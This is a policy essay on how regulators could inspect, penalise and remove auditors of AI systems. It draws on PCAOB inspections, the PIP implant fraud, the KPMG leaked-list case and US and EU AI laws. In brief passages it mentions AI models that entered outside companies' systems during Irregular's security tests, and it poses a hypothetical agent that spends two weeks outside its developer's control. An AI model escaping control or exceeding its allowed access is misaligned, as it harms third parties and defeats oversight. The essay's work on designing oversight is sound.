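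#### Better audits or softer inspections?

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the latest figures. Inspectors looked at 64 audits at each of the four firms, and the post puts the odds that the combined improvement was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of between 14% and 17%. The board dated all four reports on the same day the previous year, but up to nine weeks apart this time. A firm can dispute a draft report's findings with the board, then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, to review the final version. The post's author suspects that the board or the SEC removed some findings, but concedes that this is speculation because the law keeps the whole process secret.

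Some of the evidence points the other way. EY attributes its lower rate to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's combined rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so 8% is less unusual than it seems next to the rates for 2022 and 2023. The rates at BDO and Grant Thornton also fell sharply, which makes special favours for the Big Four less likely but would be consistent with softer inspections for everyone.

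A deficiency rate depends on how strict the inspectors are and which audits they choose, as well as on how good the audits are, so outsiders cannot judge audit quality from the rate alone. An AI authority could reduce this problem by choosing a fixed share of its sample at random each year, judging it by the same criteria and publishing that result separately. It could also publish how many findings it dropped after a challenge, without naming the clients.

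The PCAOB is in a weaker position than it was two years ago. The U.S. House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it, but the Senate removed the proposal. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Canadian Accountant reports a 9% budget cut and a staff cut of about 5%. In June 2026 the new chair set out plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board has also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

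In November 2026 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) split its enforcement division into five units. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) lists one called the Super Intelligence Unit. Despite its name, the unit would have no authority over an AI auditor that did not also audit listed companies or brokers, because the board's powers cover only auditors who do that work.

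#### What file inspection could do for AI

An inspector of AI audits could ask for the raw results of each test, the version of the model and the names of the people who reviewed the work. This would expose an auditor that certified tests it never ran. It would be less useful for deciding whether the auditor chose the right tests, because AI auditing has few settled standards like those the PCAOB uses to judge files. Inspection also depends on what records the auditor has kept. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' notes and copies, so an inspector there might have few records to check.

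One of the PCAOB's publication rules would suit AI auditing well. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published further parts of two old reports because criticisms in them remained unresolved after the deadline. A similar rule would give AI auditors time to repair a weakness before clients and attackers learned of it, and the threat of publication would give them a strong reason to do so.

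### Eight announced visits

File inspection works badly if the people being inspected know what the inspector will look at, which is why the leaked PCAOB inspection lists that KPMG used were valuable. The best-known European example is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer that filled many of its implants with cheap silicone not approved for medical use.

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system as the notified body required by European law. Its inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the unapproved silicone. The inspectors did not test the implants or examine the company's business records. Purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold.

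Inspectors from the French medical devices regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they visited the factory after an unusual number of implants had ruptured. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison in 2013.

TÜV Rheinland has always said that PIP deceived it too. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if evidence suggested a device did not meet the rules. In 2021, a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. This failure of competence or care let the fraud continue for years, even though the certifier was not part of it.

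In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices, visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years and check samples of their products. The later Medical Devices Regulation made surprise visits compulsory at least once every five years. These visits help to catch dishonest manufacturers. The EU also introduced joint inspections of the notified bodies themselves, in which experts from the Commission and other member states join the national authority. This helps to catch careless notified bodies and national authorities that are too easy on them.

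An AI developer could deceive an auditor much as PIP did, by supplying a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells. The auditor could check for this by opening an ordinary customer account, running some of the same tests without notice and comparing the results. This would not work for models that the developer uses only internally, so for those the auditor would need access to the company's logs. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to audit providers periodically and lets them run extra tests, but it does not expressly require surprise visits.

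### California waits for a complaint

California's AB 1405 provides for none of these inspections. By 1 January 2029, the Government Operations Agency must create a way on its website for people to report misconduct by registered auditors. According to the text on CalMatters, the agency "may investigate" an auditor "upon receiving a report" of a violation, and may then obtain the information it reasonably needs. Auditors will have to keep ten years of files, but the law gives the agency no express power to open them without such a report, and no duty to investigate when it gets one.

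A system that depends on complaints works well when victims know that something has gone wrong, as a patient usually does when a surgeon operates on the wrong knee. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the client but does not require anyone to publish it, so the person best placed to notice a false pass is often the client who wanted it. Competitors may suspect that an auditor is too lenient but will rarely have proof.

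The most useful complaints will probably come from the auditor's own staff. AB 1405's whistleblower rule protects them even if their contracts forbid such reports. When the bill was before the Senate, industry groups including TechNet argued that California's general whistleblower law already protected these employees and that a second set of rules would confuse them. The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded the objection, but the legislature kept the protection. Some overlap seems acceptable for the sake of a rule that mentions AI auditors by name. A more serious problem is that the rule covers only an "employee". Evaluators may bring in outside specialists for short technical jobs, and a contractor who saw colleagues inventing results might have to rely on other laws for protection.

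The law is also unclear about whether the agency can investigate accountants. The agency refers an accountant to the California Board of Accountancy once it "determines" that the accountant has broken the rules, but its own power to investigate applies "except as provided" by that referral rule. On a strict reading, the agency might have to decide that an accountant has broken the rules before anybody has investigated. A more sensible reading would let the agency make initial inquiries and then hand over the case, and the agency could confirm that reading by regulation.

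#### When an incident contradicts a clean audit

An incident can reveal a bad audit even if nobody complains, as the ruptured implants did in the PIP case. If an auditor certifies in March that a developer's monitoring works, and in June an AI agent spends two weeks outside the company's control before anyone notices, somebody should reread the March audit.

The incident does not prove that the auditor did anything wrong. The developer may have changed the model in April, or the auditor may never have examined the part that failed. AB 1405 requires an audit report to list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access. An auditor who listed the failed control as unexamined has probably been honest. If the auditor reported that the control worked, an investigator should ask to see the tests.

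California does not, however, require the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to the agency that runs the auditor registry. An incident report also describes what the model did and may not mention the auditor, so it might not count as a report "alleging a violation". An official could deal with this by attaching a short written allegation, since AB 1405 does not require reports to come from outside government.

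The legislature could solve the problem more cleanly by letting the agency inspect a sample of audits each year, plus any audit of a system later involved in a serious incident. These inspections would not need much new money, because AB 1405 already allows registration fees to cover the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If few auditors register, each would have to pay a larger share of that cost, so the sample might have to be small.

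### The Irregular tests

In 2026, models from Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests run with Irregular, a company that evaluates the security of AI models. A failure like this is easy to notice, because the outside company may have records of the intrusion. It is harder to work out what kind of failure it was, because the intrusion alone does not show who set up the test environment or whether anyone was dishonest.

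An investigator should separate failures of competence, where an evaluator does honest work badly, from breaches of integrity, where it lies, hides something or lets a conflict of interest affect its work. The difference affects which penalty is fair. The findings in the table are hypothetical and do not describe what happened in these tests.

| What an investigator might find | What it would suggest |
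|---|---|
| A wrong network setting left the test connected to the internet | A competence failure by whoever configured the network |
| Nobody on the evaluator's team had the security expertise for the test | A competence failure, and an integrity breach if the evaluator had claimed that expertise |
| The developer wrongly told the evaluator that the environment was sealed | A failure by the developer, unless the evaluator should have checked |
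| The evaluator certified that it had checked the seal, but never did | An integrity breach |
| The evaluator saw the intrusion and left it out of its report | An integrity breach |

The same intrusion could fit any row of the table, so an authority that looked only at the harm would treat an honest mistake and a cover-up alike. Most of the evidence that distinguishes them is in dated records, such as network settings, messages between staff and earlier drafts of the report. An authority should therefore order everyone involved to preserve their records as soon as it hears of an intrusion. Prompt disclosure by the evaluator would support an honest explanation, but a second identical mistake after a warning would be harder to excuse.

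Even after 2029, AB 1405 might not give California the power to investigate a case like this, because a test of a model's hacking ability that a developer commissions for its own purposes may not count as a covered audit. If an employee of the company whose system the model entered filed a misconduct report, the agency might have to reply that it could not act.

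## Grading the penalties

An authority should have a range of penalties for dishonest or careless auditors. If the law allows only expulsion, an official must either end an auditor's business over a late form or do nothing, and will usually do nothing. If small fines are the only penalty, a large firm can pay them out of a single fee. A graded scale avoids both problems and lets auditors know in advance roughly what penalty each breach carries.

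### Building the scale

A drafter grades penalties by sorting breaches according to harm, intent and repetition, setting a range of penalties for each class, and listing the facts that raise or lower the penalty within that range.

Penalties in AI auditing should account for the harm a breach could foreseeably have caused, as well as the harm it did cause. An auditor who falsely certifies the safeguards on a model that could help someone build a weapon commits a very serious breach, even if nobody ever uses the model that way. US securities law already includes risk when setting penalties. According to the SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025), the maximum fine on a firm in the commission's own proceedings is $118,225 for an ordinary breach, $591,127 for fraud, and $1,182,251 for fraud that causes or risks substantial losses to others.

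Intent ranges from carelessness, through recklessness (seeing an obvious risk and going ahead anyway), to knowing misconduct. It makes sense to punish reckless and knowing breaches equally, because an investigator can rarely prove what an auditor was thinking.

A rule that increases penalties for repeated violations needs a time limit and a method for counting them. If an auditor makes the same mistake in 30 tests during one audit, the law should specify whether that is one violation or 30. With a maximum of $1 million per violation, the counting method could change the total penalty by $29 million.

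The penalty range for each class should exceed what the auditor stood to gain, adjusted for the chance of escaping detection. If an auditor saves $300,000 by inventing test results and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $1.5 million to make the fraud unprofitable on average.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act has a good starting list of facts for placing a case within its penalty range. It includes how long the breach lasted, what the offender gained, the offender's size, whether it reported the breach itself, how far it cooperated and what it did to limit the damage. For auditors, a drafter might add the seniority of the people involved and any attempt to alter records. An authority should not count the same fact twice, so if intent has already put a case in a higher class, it should not also raise the fine within that class.

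### The Sarbanes-Oxley ladder

Section 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 contains the fullest existing scale for auditors. It governs discipline by the PCAOB, the board that inspects the auditors of US listed companies. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *15 USC 7215*, the board may:

- censure a firm or person, which is a formal reprimand;
- require extra training;
- impose a fine;
- limit what a firm or person may do, temporarily or permanently;
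- suspend or bar a person from working with any registered audit firm;
- suspend or revoke a firm's registration.

For a single careless breach, the board can censure, require training and impose a fine up to the lower of two maximums. It needs to find knowing or reckless conduct, or repeated carelessness, before it can limit activities, bar people, revoke registration or impose a fine up to the higher maximum.

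| Maximum fine per violation | Person | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | $174,109 | $3,482,201 |
| Knowing or reckless breach, or repeated carelessness | $1,305,824 | $26,116,495 |

Congress set these maximum penalties at $100,000 and $2 million for ordinary breaches, and $750,000 and $15 million for more serious ones. Inflation adjustments have since raised them by 74%. The figures in the table date from January 2025 and still apply. The SEC's *No Adjustment to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2026) explains that a lapse in government funding prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price index, so there was no increase for 2026. A state legislature would need its own inflation clause, because the federal adjustment covers only federal penalties.

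The separate maximum fines for people and firms are worth copying. A fine that would ruin a junior auditor would be trivial for a global accounting firm, so section 105 sets the maximum for firms 20 times higher. The board can also punish a firm or a supervisor for failing to supervise someone who broke the rules. A supervisor has a defence if the firm had reasonable procedures and the supervisor followed them and had no reason to suspect that others were ignoring them.

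The board can suspend or bar auditors who refuse to cooperate with an investigation, or revoke their firm's registration, without proving any other breach. Otherwise auditors could avoid a serious penalty by withholding the files that would prove they had acted knowingly. Section 105 also makes it unlawful for a barred person to wilfully join another registered firm, and for a firm to employ someone it should have known was barred.

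The board has used the upper part of the scale. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over widespread cheating on training exams. The fine was close to the maximum at the time for a single knowing violation. The board also barred the firm's former head of assurance for life, but the firm kept its registration.

For AI auditing, the main weakness of section 105 is that its two classes depend on intent and repetition but not on harm. The board can consider harm when it chooses a penalty, but it cannot revoke a firm's registration or even temporarily limit its work for one careless mistake. That restriction is sensible when the mistake is a misstated set of accounts, but harder to defend when an auditor's carelessness lets someone steal a frontier model. An AI law could allow temporary limits after a single careless breach if the potential harm was grave, and reserve permanent removal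 for knowing or repeated breaches.

### How the AI laws punish auditors

None of the American AI laws fines an auditor directly for bad work.

| Law | Fine on the auditor | Other sanctions on the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | None of its own | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), compliance auditor | None | None |
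| FRONTIER Act (bill), licensed IVO | None | Loss of licence |
| EU AI Act, notified body | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal of its status |

AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency refer a violation to the Attorney General "or other appropriate enforcement authority", according to CalMatters. The Attorney General would have to find a penalty in another law, most likely the unfair competition law, whose fines are small. The agency could publish a scale of penalties by rule, with warnings for minor breaches and removal for serious ones, but it probably could not create a fine without the legislature's permission.

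Licensed accountants face more finely graded discipline, because the California Board of Accountancy handles their cases and can fine them or put them on probation as well as revoke their licences. Two people who audited the same model and broke the same rule could therefore receive quite different penalties.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes fines for developers that fail to publish or report, make false statements or break their own safety frameworks, but none for auditors. Illinois's SB 315 sets no consequence for a lead auditor who falsely signs the audit report, so the state would have to rely on general fraud law.

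The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, forbids licensed IVOs to make knowing and material misrepresentations or omissions in their reports, but it imposes fines only on developers. An IVO that lied in an audit could not be fined under the bill, although a developer that misled the government in its response to the audit could be. General criminal law would cover part of the gap, because IVOs would send their reports directly to the Commerce Department, and knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison. An IVO could also lose its licence, but the bill's compliance auditors would not face that penalty because they would not be licensed.

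For IVOs, the bill would make revocation too easy to trigger. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to write regulations requiring revocation after certain findings, including that the IVO "has failed to comply with its obligations". Those obligations include keeping records for five years and filing certain urgent reports within seven days. Under a literal reading, an IVO that filed on the eighth day would have to lose its licence. The regulations must also cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so the Under Secretary could try to reserve revocation for serious failures. Congress could make that limit explicit by inserting the word "materially" and adding a fine for lesser breaches.

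Only the EU fines AI auditors under its AI law. Article 99 has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers notified bodies that break the rules on independence, competence, confidentiality procedures or subcontracting. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. It seems odd that misleading an authority has a lower maximum than breaking a rule on subcontractors.

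The lower of the two figures applies to small and medium-sized firms. A notified body with a turnover of €5 million could therefore pay at most €150,000, even for deliberately certifying a dangerous system. Member states set the detailed penalties.

### Bans on new clients

When a fine is too light a penalty but closing the firm is too severe, a regulator can temporarily ban the firm from taking new clients. The firm keeps its staff and current work, and clients who did nothing wrong keep their auditor, but new business goes to competitors. Regulators in both the United States and Europe have imposed such bans on EY.

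In the American case, EY (then Ernst & Young) audited the software company PeopleSoft in the 1990s while also doing business with it, including work for customers installing its software. In April 2004 an SEC administrative judge barred the firm for six months from accepting new audit clients among US-listed companies. The firm also had to repay about $1.7 million in audit fees, plus interest, and hire an outside consultant to review its independence rules. The penalty was for the conflict of interest, and the SEC had not alleged that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong.

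EY had approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade before Wirecard collapsed in 2020, when €1.9 billion it claimed to have turned out not to exist. In 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, barred EY for two years from taking on new audits of "public-interest" companies, which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. It also fined the firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. EY's German business had revenue of more than €2 billion a year, so the firm's fine equaled about two hours of revenue. The ban was the heavier penalty, because European companies have to change auditors periodically and EY could not replace the clients it lost during that time.

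There is little evidence that these bans improve auditing. EY remained one of the four largest firms after both. In 2004 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was creating more work than the big firms could easily handle, which probably reduced the effect of losing six months of new business. In Germany, Commerzbank and others had decided to leave EY before the ban, so the effect of the penalty is hard to separate from that of the scandal. The 2004 ban also did not produce lasting integrity. In 2022 EY paid the SEC $100 million because its American auditors had cheated on ethics exams and the firm had misled investigators about it, although this was a different kind of misconduct, mostly by different people.

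A ban on new clients needs careful drafting in AI auditing because there are so few clients. Suppose an evaluator already works for four of the eight largest developers. If yearly renewals count as existing business, a six-month ban might have no effect, since no other developer may be looking for an auditor in that period. If renewals count as new business, the ban could take away all four clients and amount to a suspension. A reasonable compromise would be to let the evaluator renew its current contracts but bar it from adding clients, services or subcontracts for at least a year, so that the ban covers a full round of annual audits.

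### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

KPMG's American firm provides the best example of how different penalties work on the same breach. In 2014 the PCAOB reported that 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected (46%) were deficient, up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG wanted better results and hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped inspect the firm.

The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) reports that Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive on his last day at the PCAOB in 2015. They included the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year, the parts of each audit that inspectors would focus on, and the criteria for choosing them. At lunch on his first day at KPMG, colleagues asked him about the inspections. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner responsible for audit quality, asked whether a particular bank was on the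 list. According to Sweet, Middendorf told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from".

The 2015 list arrived too late to be much use, because KPMG had already locked the working papers for all but two of the audits. In 2016 senior staff obtained the new list in time to have colleagues revise the papers for audits that KPMG had already signed, and the firm's inspection results improved substantially. They got the list again in 2017, but other KPMG employees found out and told the firm's leaders before anyone could change the papers. Sweet also helped a partner pitch for a Spanish bank's business by passing on the PCAOB's confidential criticisms of the work of another Spanish bank's auditor.

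Two inspections leaders at the PCAOB helped Sweet. Cynthia Holder gave him information before she joined KPMG herself, and Jeffrey Wada supplied later lists. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* alleges that Wada leaked the board's data while looking for a job at KPMG. Rules on job-seeking therefore need to cover a regulator's staff as well as auditors.

#### The firm's penalty

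In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle with the SEC over its illicit use of PCAOB data and cheating on internal training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). Some auditors had changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and passed with fewer than 25% of their answers correct. Some of the exams were part of training that the SEC had ordered after an earlier audit failure. KPMG admitted the facts, accepted an order not to repeat the violations and hired an independent consultant to check its ethics controls.

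The misconduct over the lists was knowing, continued for three years, involved senior partners and included altering records, all of which point to a severe penalty. In KPMG's favour, its own staff exposed the 2017 leak and the firm removed the people responsible. Its American revenue was then more than $9 billion a year, so the fine equalled about two days' revenue. KPMG kept its registration and remained free to take new clients. A temporary ban on taking new clients would have suited this case well, especially as a partner had tried to use the stolen information to win a client.

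#### What became of the convictions

Prosecutors charged six people, and all six were convicted, four after pleading guilty. Middendorf received a sentence of a year and a day, according to *Former KPMG Executive Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Wada received nine months, according to the office's *Former PCAOB Employee Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information*.

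None of the convictions survived. Most of the charges relied on the federal wire fraud law, which covers schemes to obtain money or property. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a government agency's confidential plans for regulation were not "property" under that law. Prosecutors accepted that the PCAOB's inspection lists were not property either, because they were valuable only for regulation. In December 2023 the same court sent the cases of Middendorf and Wada back for dismissal (King & Spalding, *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader*, 2023).

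Holder's convictions were the last to be set aside, in March 2024. She had already served her eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). One of her convictions, for conspiring to defraud the SEC, did not depend on the meaning of property. The judge set it aside anyway because a jury had acquitted two of her co-defendants of the same charge, and he thought it unfair to leave her worse off for pleading guilty.

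The professional penalties lasted longer. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) reports that all six were barred from practising before the SEC and that most lost or surrendered their accounting licences. Scott Marcello, the firm's former vice chair for audit, agreed to pay $100,000 for failing to stop the scheme. But the SEC dropped further administrative cases against Middendorf and Wada because it had failed to control access to its own computer files, an unrelated problem that led it to dismiss 42 cases.

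An AI law should forbid anyone to disclose, obtain or use the authority's confidential plans without permission. The punishment for a leak should not depend on whether the information is property. A developer's trade secrets normally are property, but a regulator's list of the audits it plans to check would raise the same problem as the PCAOB's list. The ban should cover obtaining and using the plans because Sweet could not have changed any inspection result without colleagues who were willing to act on what he took.

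### A sample penalty table for an AI auditor

The figures in the following table are illustrative and do not appear in any existing law. "Revenue" means a firm's annual revenue from AI work, because a penalty of 25% of a global accounting firm's total revenue would be far out of proportion. "Potential harm" means the harm the breach could foreseeably have caused.

| Breach | Penalty for a person | Penalty for a firm |
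|---|---|---|
| Careless, with little potential harm | Warning or training | Warning, or a fine of up to 1% of revenue |
| Careless, with serious potential harm; or a second careless breach within five years | Training, supervised work or a fine of up to $20,000 | Fine of 1% to 4% of revenue; outside review of its controls |
| Knowing or reckless, with little potential harm | Fine of $10,000 to $100,000; bar of up to two years | Fine of 4% to 10% of revenue; ban on new clients for up to a year |
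| Knowing or reckless, with serious potential harm; or a second knowing or reckless breach within five years | Fine of $50,000 to $500,000; bar of two years to life | Fine of 10% to 25% of revenue; suspension or cancellation |

A firm responsible for a knowing or reckless breach would also repay its fee for the audit. Suppose an auditor has $5 million in revenue from AI work and charges $500,000 per audit.

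**Late disclosure of a conflict.** A member of the audit team inherits shares in the developer and tells her firm six weeks later, before it signs the report. A colleague repeats her work and gets the same results. If she overlooked the rule, this is a careless breach with little potential harm. A warning would be enough for her, and the firm could pay up to $50,000, or perhaps nothing if it had asked its staff about their shares at the start. If she hid the shares, she would face a fine of at least $10,000 and possibly a bar. Under AB 1405, the agency could remove the firm from the registry in either case, and the law does not specify when that would be excessive.

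Suppose an engineer accidentally uploads a file to a public website explaining how to switch off a model's safeguards. The engineer's firm notices two days later, removes the file and tells the developer within the hour. The breach is careless but could have caused serious harm, so the fine would be between $50,000 and $200,000. The authority could choose a figure near the bottom of that range if the website's records show that nobody opened the file, but a figure near the top would be fairer if the firm had ignored earlier warnings about its upload rules. If the engineer had sold the file, the breach would belong in the most serious class, and the engineer could also be prosecuted for stealing a trade secret. Without an express duty of confidentiality, AB 1405 might not cover the accidental leak.

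Suppose a lead auditor knowingly files a false report, certifying that his firm ran 40 tests of a model's ability to help build weapons when it ran none of them. The firm would be fined between $500,000 and $1.25 million and would also repay its $500,000 fee. If skipping the tests saved $300,000 and the chance of detection was 20%, the fine would have to exceed $1 million for the expected fine and repayment to outweigh the savings. The authority should start near the top of the range unless it also cancels the firm's registration, which it should do if the managers knew about the lie. If the lead auditor deceived them too, and got around sensible checks, it would be fairer to bar him for many years and suspend the firm only until an outsider has re-examined his other audits.

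## Suspending, cancelling and debarring

Removal from a register can end an auditor's business, and it leaves all of the auditor's clients without an auditor at once. Honest auditors need protection from mistaken decisions, but a careful decision might take a year, and a dishonest auditor should not keep signing reports in the meantime. Debarment, which excludes a firm from public contracts, raises similar problems but can also be applied to developers. They hold no licence that a government could cancel, but several sell to governments.

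### Grounds for removal

Under California's AB 1405, any violation is grounds for removing an auditor from the registry. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act list more specific grounds for independent verification organizations (IVOs).

| Problem | SB 813: matters to consider | FRONTIER Act: findings that require revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | Material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or required disclosures | A materially misleading or inaccurate plan |
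| Conflicts of interest | Conflicts that impair independence | A material change that compromises independence from the AI industry |
| Poor work | Failure to follow appropriate standards | Departure from its plan that materially impairs its work |
| Poor records | Inadequate documentation | No separate ground |
| Poor security | Lapses in cybersecurity | No separate ground |
| Outdated methods | No separate ground | Methods that new technology has made obsolete |
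| Bad results | No separate ground | Models it verified did not reach acceptable risk mitigation, with one exception |
| Anything else | Conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question | Any failure to comply with its obligations |

California's agency only has to consider the matters in SB 813, according to the text on GovBuddy, so it can decide that a minor lapse deserves no penalty. The U.S. House bill would require the Under Secretary for AI Security to revoke the licence after making any of the listed findings. That bill grew from a milder June 2026 draft, under which a licence "may be revoked" for material failures of independence, obsolete methods or non-compliance, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office.

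The grounds may change again. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the House bill is being rewritten so that it would not override stricter state laws, and that the full revised text was unpublished as of 29 November.

SB 813's cybersecurity ground partly makes up for the missing duty of confidentiality, since it would cover an auditor who left a client's files on an open server. If an auditor gossiped about a client at dinner, the agency would have to rely on the general integrity ground, because there would be no cybersecurity lapse.

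The agency may also learn of a conflict late. An IVO reports changes in its funding and governance once a year, and the first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. If a developer's largest investor bought an IVO a month after designation, the agency might not hear of it from the IVO for 11 months. The agency could shorten this delay by requiring notice of any ownership change within, say, ten days.

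Obsolete methods are a poor reason to revoke an auditor's licence automatically, because AI testing methods can go out of date in months without any misconduct by the auditor. It would be fairer to order the auditor to update its methods by a deadline and to cancel the licence only if it missed the deadline.

Under *Article 36* of the EU AI Act, a notified body can lose its designation if it no longer meets the admission requirements or does not fulfil its obligations. The national authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation "depending on the seriousness" of the failure.

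### Judging auditors by their results

Under the most unusual of the federal grounds, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, meaning levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To keep the licence, the IVO would have to prove that it had identified the failure in a report and recommended an adequate remedy. It would also have to prove that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out that remedy, and not because of any weakness in the IVO's own work.

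There is a reasonable case for such a test. Clients often prefer mild reports, and the bill would shield IVOs from most lawsuits. An auditor that could lose its licence over an unsafe model would still have a strong reason to find the danger, warn about it early and check that the developer has dealt with it.

But the test doesn't take into account how careful the auditor was. A model might fail because of a flaw that no known method could have revealed, and the IVO would still lose its licence. The test is also prone to hindsight bias. A risk can be worth taking and still end badly, but after a disaster few officials would be willing to find that the risk had been acceptable.

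Auditors would have a reason to warn too often. Suppose a licence is worth $20 million in future profit, and an unnecessary warning costs the auditor $200,000 in extra work and lost goodwill. The auditor is then better off warning whenever it thinks staying silent carries more than a 1% chance of losing the licence. About one in a hundred warnings at that level would identify a real problem, and the developer would struggle to tell which one.

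The exception partly limits this, because a vague warning would not be enough for the auditor to keep its licence. The auditor must also have recommended an adequate remedy. However, the safest remedy to recommend is a drastic one, such as keeping the model off the market. That would always be adequate, and if the developer refused, any later failure would be the developer's fault. An auditor could best protect itself by recommending a long list of expensive measures that it never expected the developer to take.

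Clients would discourage over-warning, since a developer can replace an auditor that demands too much. The bill also requires the IVO to give a signed opinion on whether the developer's response to each report is adequate, within seven days of receiving it. An auditor that rejected every response would soon attract attention from the developer and the Under Secretary. These pressures would reduce over-warning, but an auditor that fears losing its licence more than losing one client would still lean towards caution. Some bias towards caution is acceptable for models that could cause a catastrophe, but too many warnings could lead developers to stop reading them.

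The wording also has two gaps that could punish good auditors. The bill does not define "verified". If the word means "assessed", an IVO could be punished after finding a serious flaw and persuading the developer to repair it within a week. The IVO would have assessed a model that failed to reach the standard, and the exception for developers who ignore its advice would not apply because this developer followed it. A court would probably read "verified" as "approved", which avoids this absurd result but gives auditors a reason never to give a clear approval.

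The other gap concerns auditors who correct their own mistakes. An IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of discovering that its earlier clean report is no longer valid. If the flaw was there from the start, the supplemental report would show that the IVO had approved a failing model because its own assessment was poor, which is a ground for revocation. The IVO would therefore be tempted to stay silent, just as a developer would be if its incident report could be used against it.

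A better rule would make a failed model a reason to investigate the auditor. The Under Secretary would cancel the licence only if a competent auditor following the approved plan would have found the flaw, and would treat prompt self-correction as a strong reason for leniency. To discourage excessive warnings, the regulations could require the auditor to rank its recommendations by seriousness. Officials could then repeat tests to check how often the auditor's most serious warnings were justified.

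### From suspension to readmission

A fair removal has several steps, and the existing laws have rules for only some of them.

**Emergency suspension.** An authority may need to stop an auditor immediately, for example if it is selling a client's secrets or shredding its files. AB 1405 gives California no express power to do so. Under the text on CalMatters, the agency must give an auditor written notice and "a reasonable opportunity to cure or contest the removal" before removing it. The auditor could keep signing reports in the meantime, unless the Attorney General persuaded a court to stop it. SB 813 requires a procedure for suspension, but suspension would not stop an IVO from auditing. The federal bill gives no express power to suspend an IVO's licence.

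The federal bill does have a good emergency procedure for developers, which a drafter could adapt for auditors. Before issuing a provisional order against a dangerous model, the Secretary of Commerce must let the developer reply and fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too immediate to wait, but must give written reasons. Once the order is issued, the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The order lapses within 45 days unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. The same timetable would suit an auditor's emergency suspension, since 45 days should be long enough to secure the files and interview the staff.

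**Notice and a chance to reply or cure.** An auditor can cure some breaches, such as an out-of-date registration or a conflict of interest involving one member of the team, but not a knowingly false report. If an auditor could keep its registration by withdrawing such a report after an investigator exposed it, it would risk nothing by filing the first one. AB 1405 leaves it to the agency to prescribe how auditors may cure or contest a removal, so the agency should specify by regulation which breaches are curable.

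SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act do not mention notice to the auditor. For federal licences, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to describe the problem in writing and give the holder a chance to show or achieve compliance before it starts to withdraw the licence. This does not apply to wilful breaches, or where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. An IVO that had filed an urgent report a day late could probably keep its licence this way, but one that failed the test based on results would find it much harder, because it could not go back and find the flaw.

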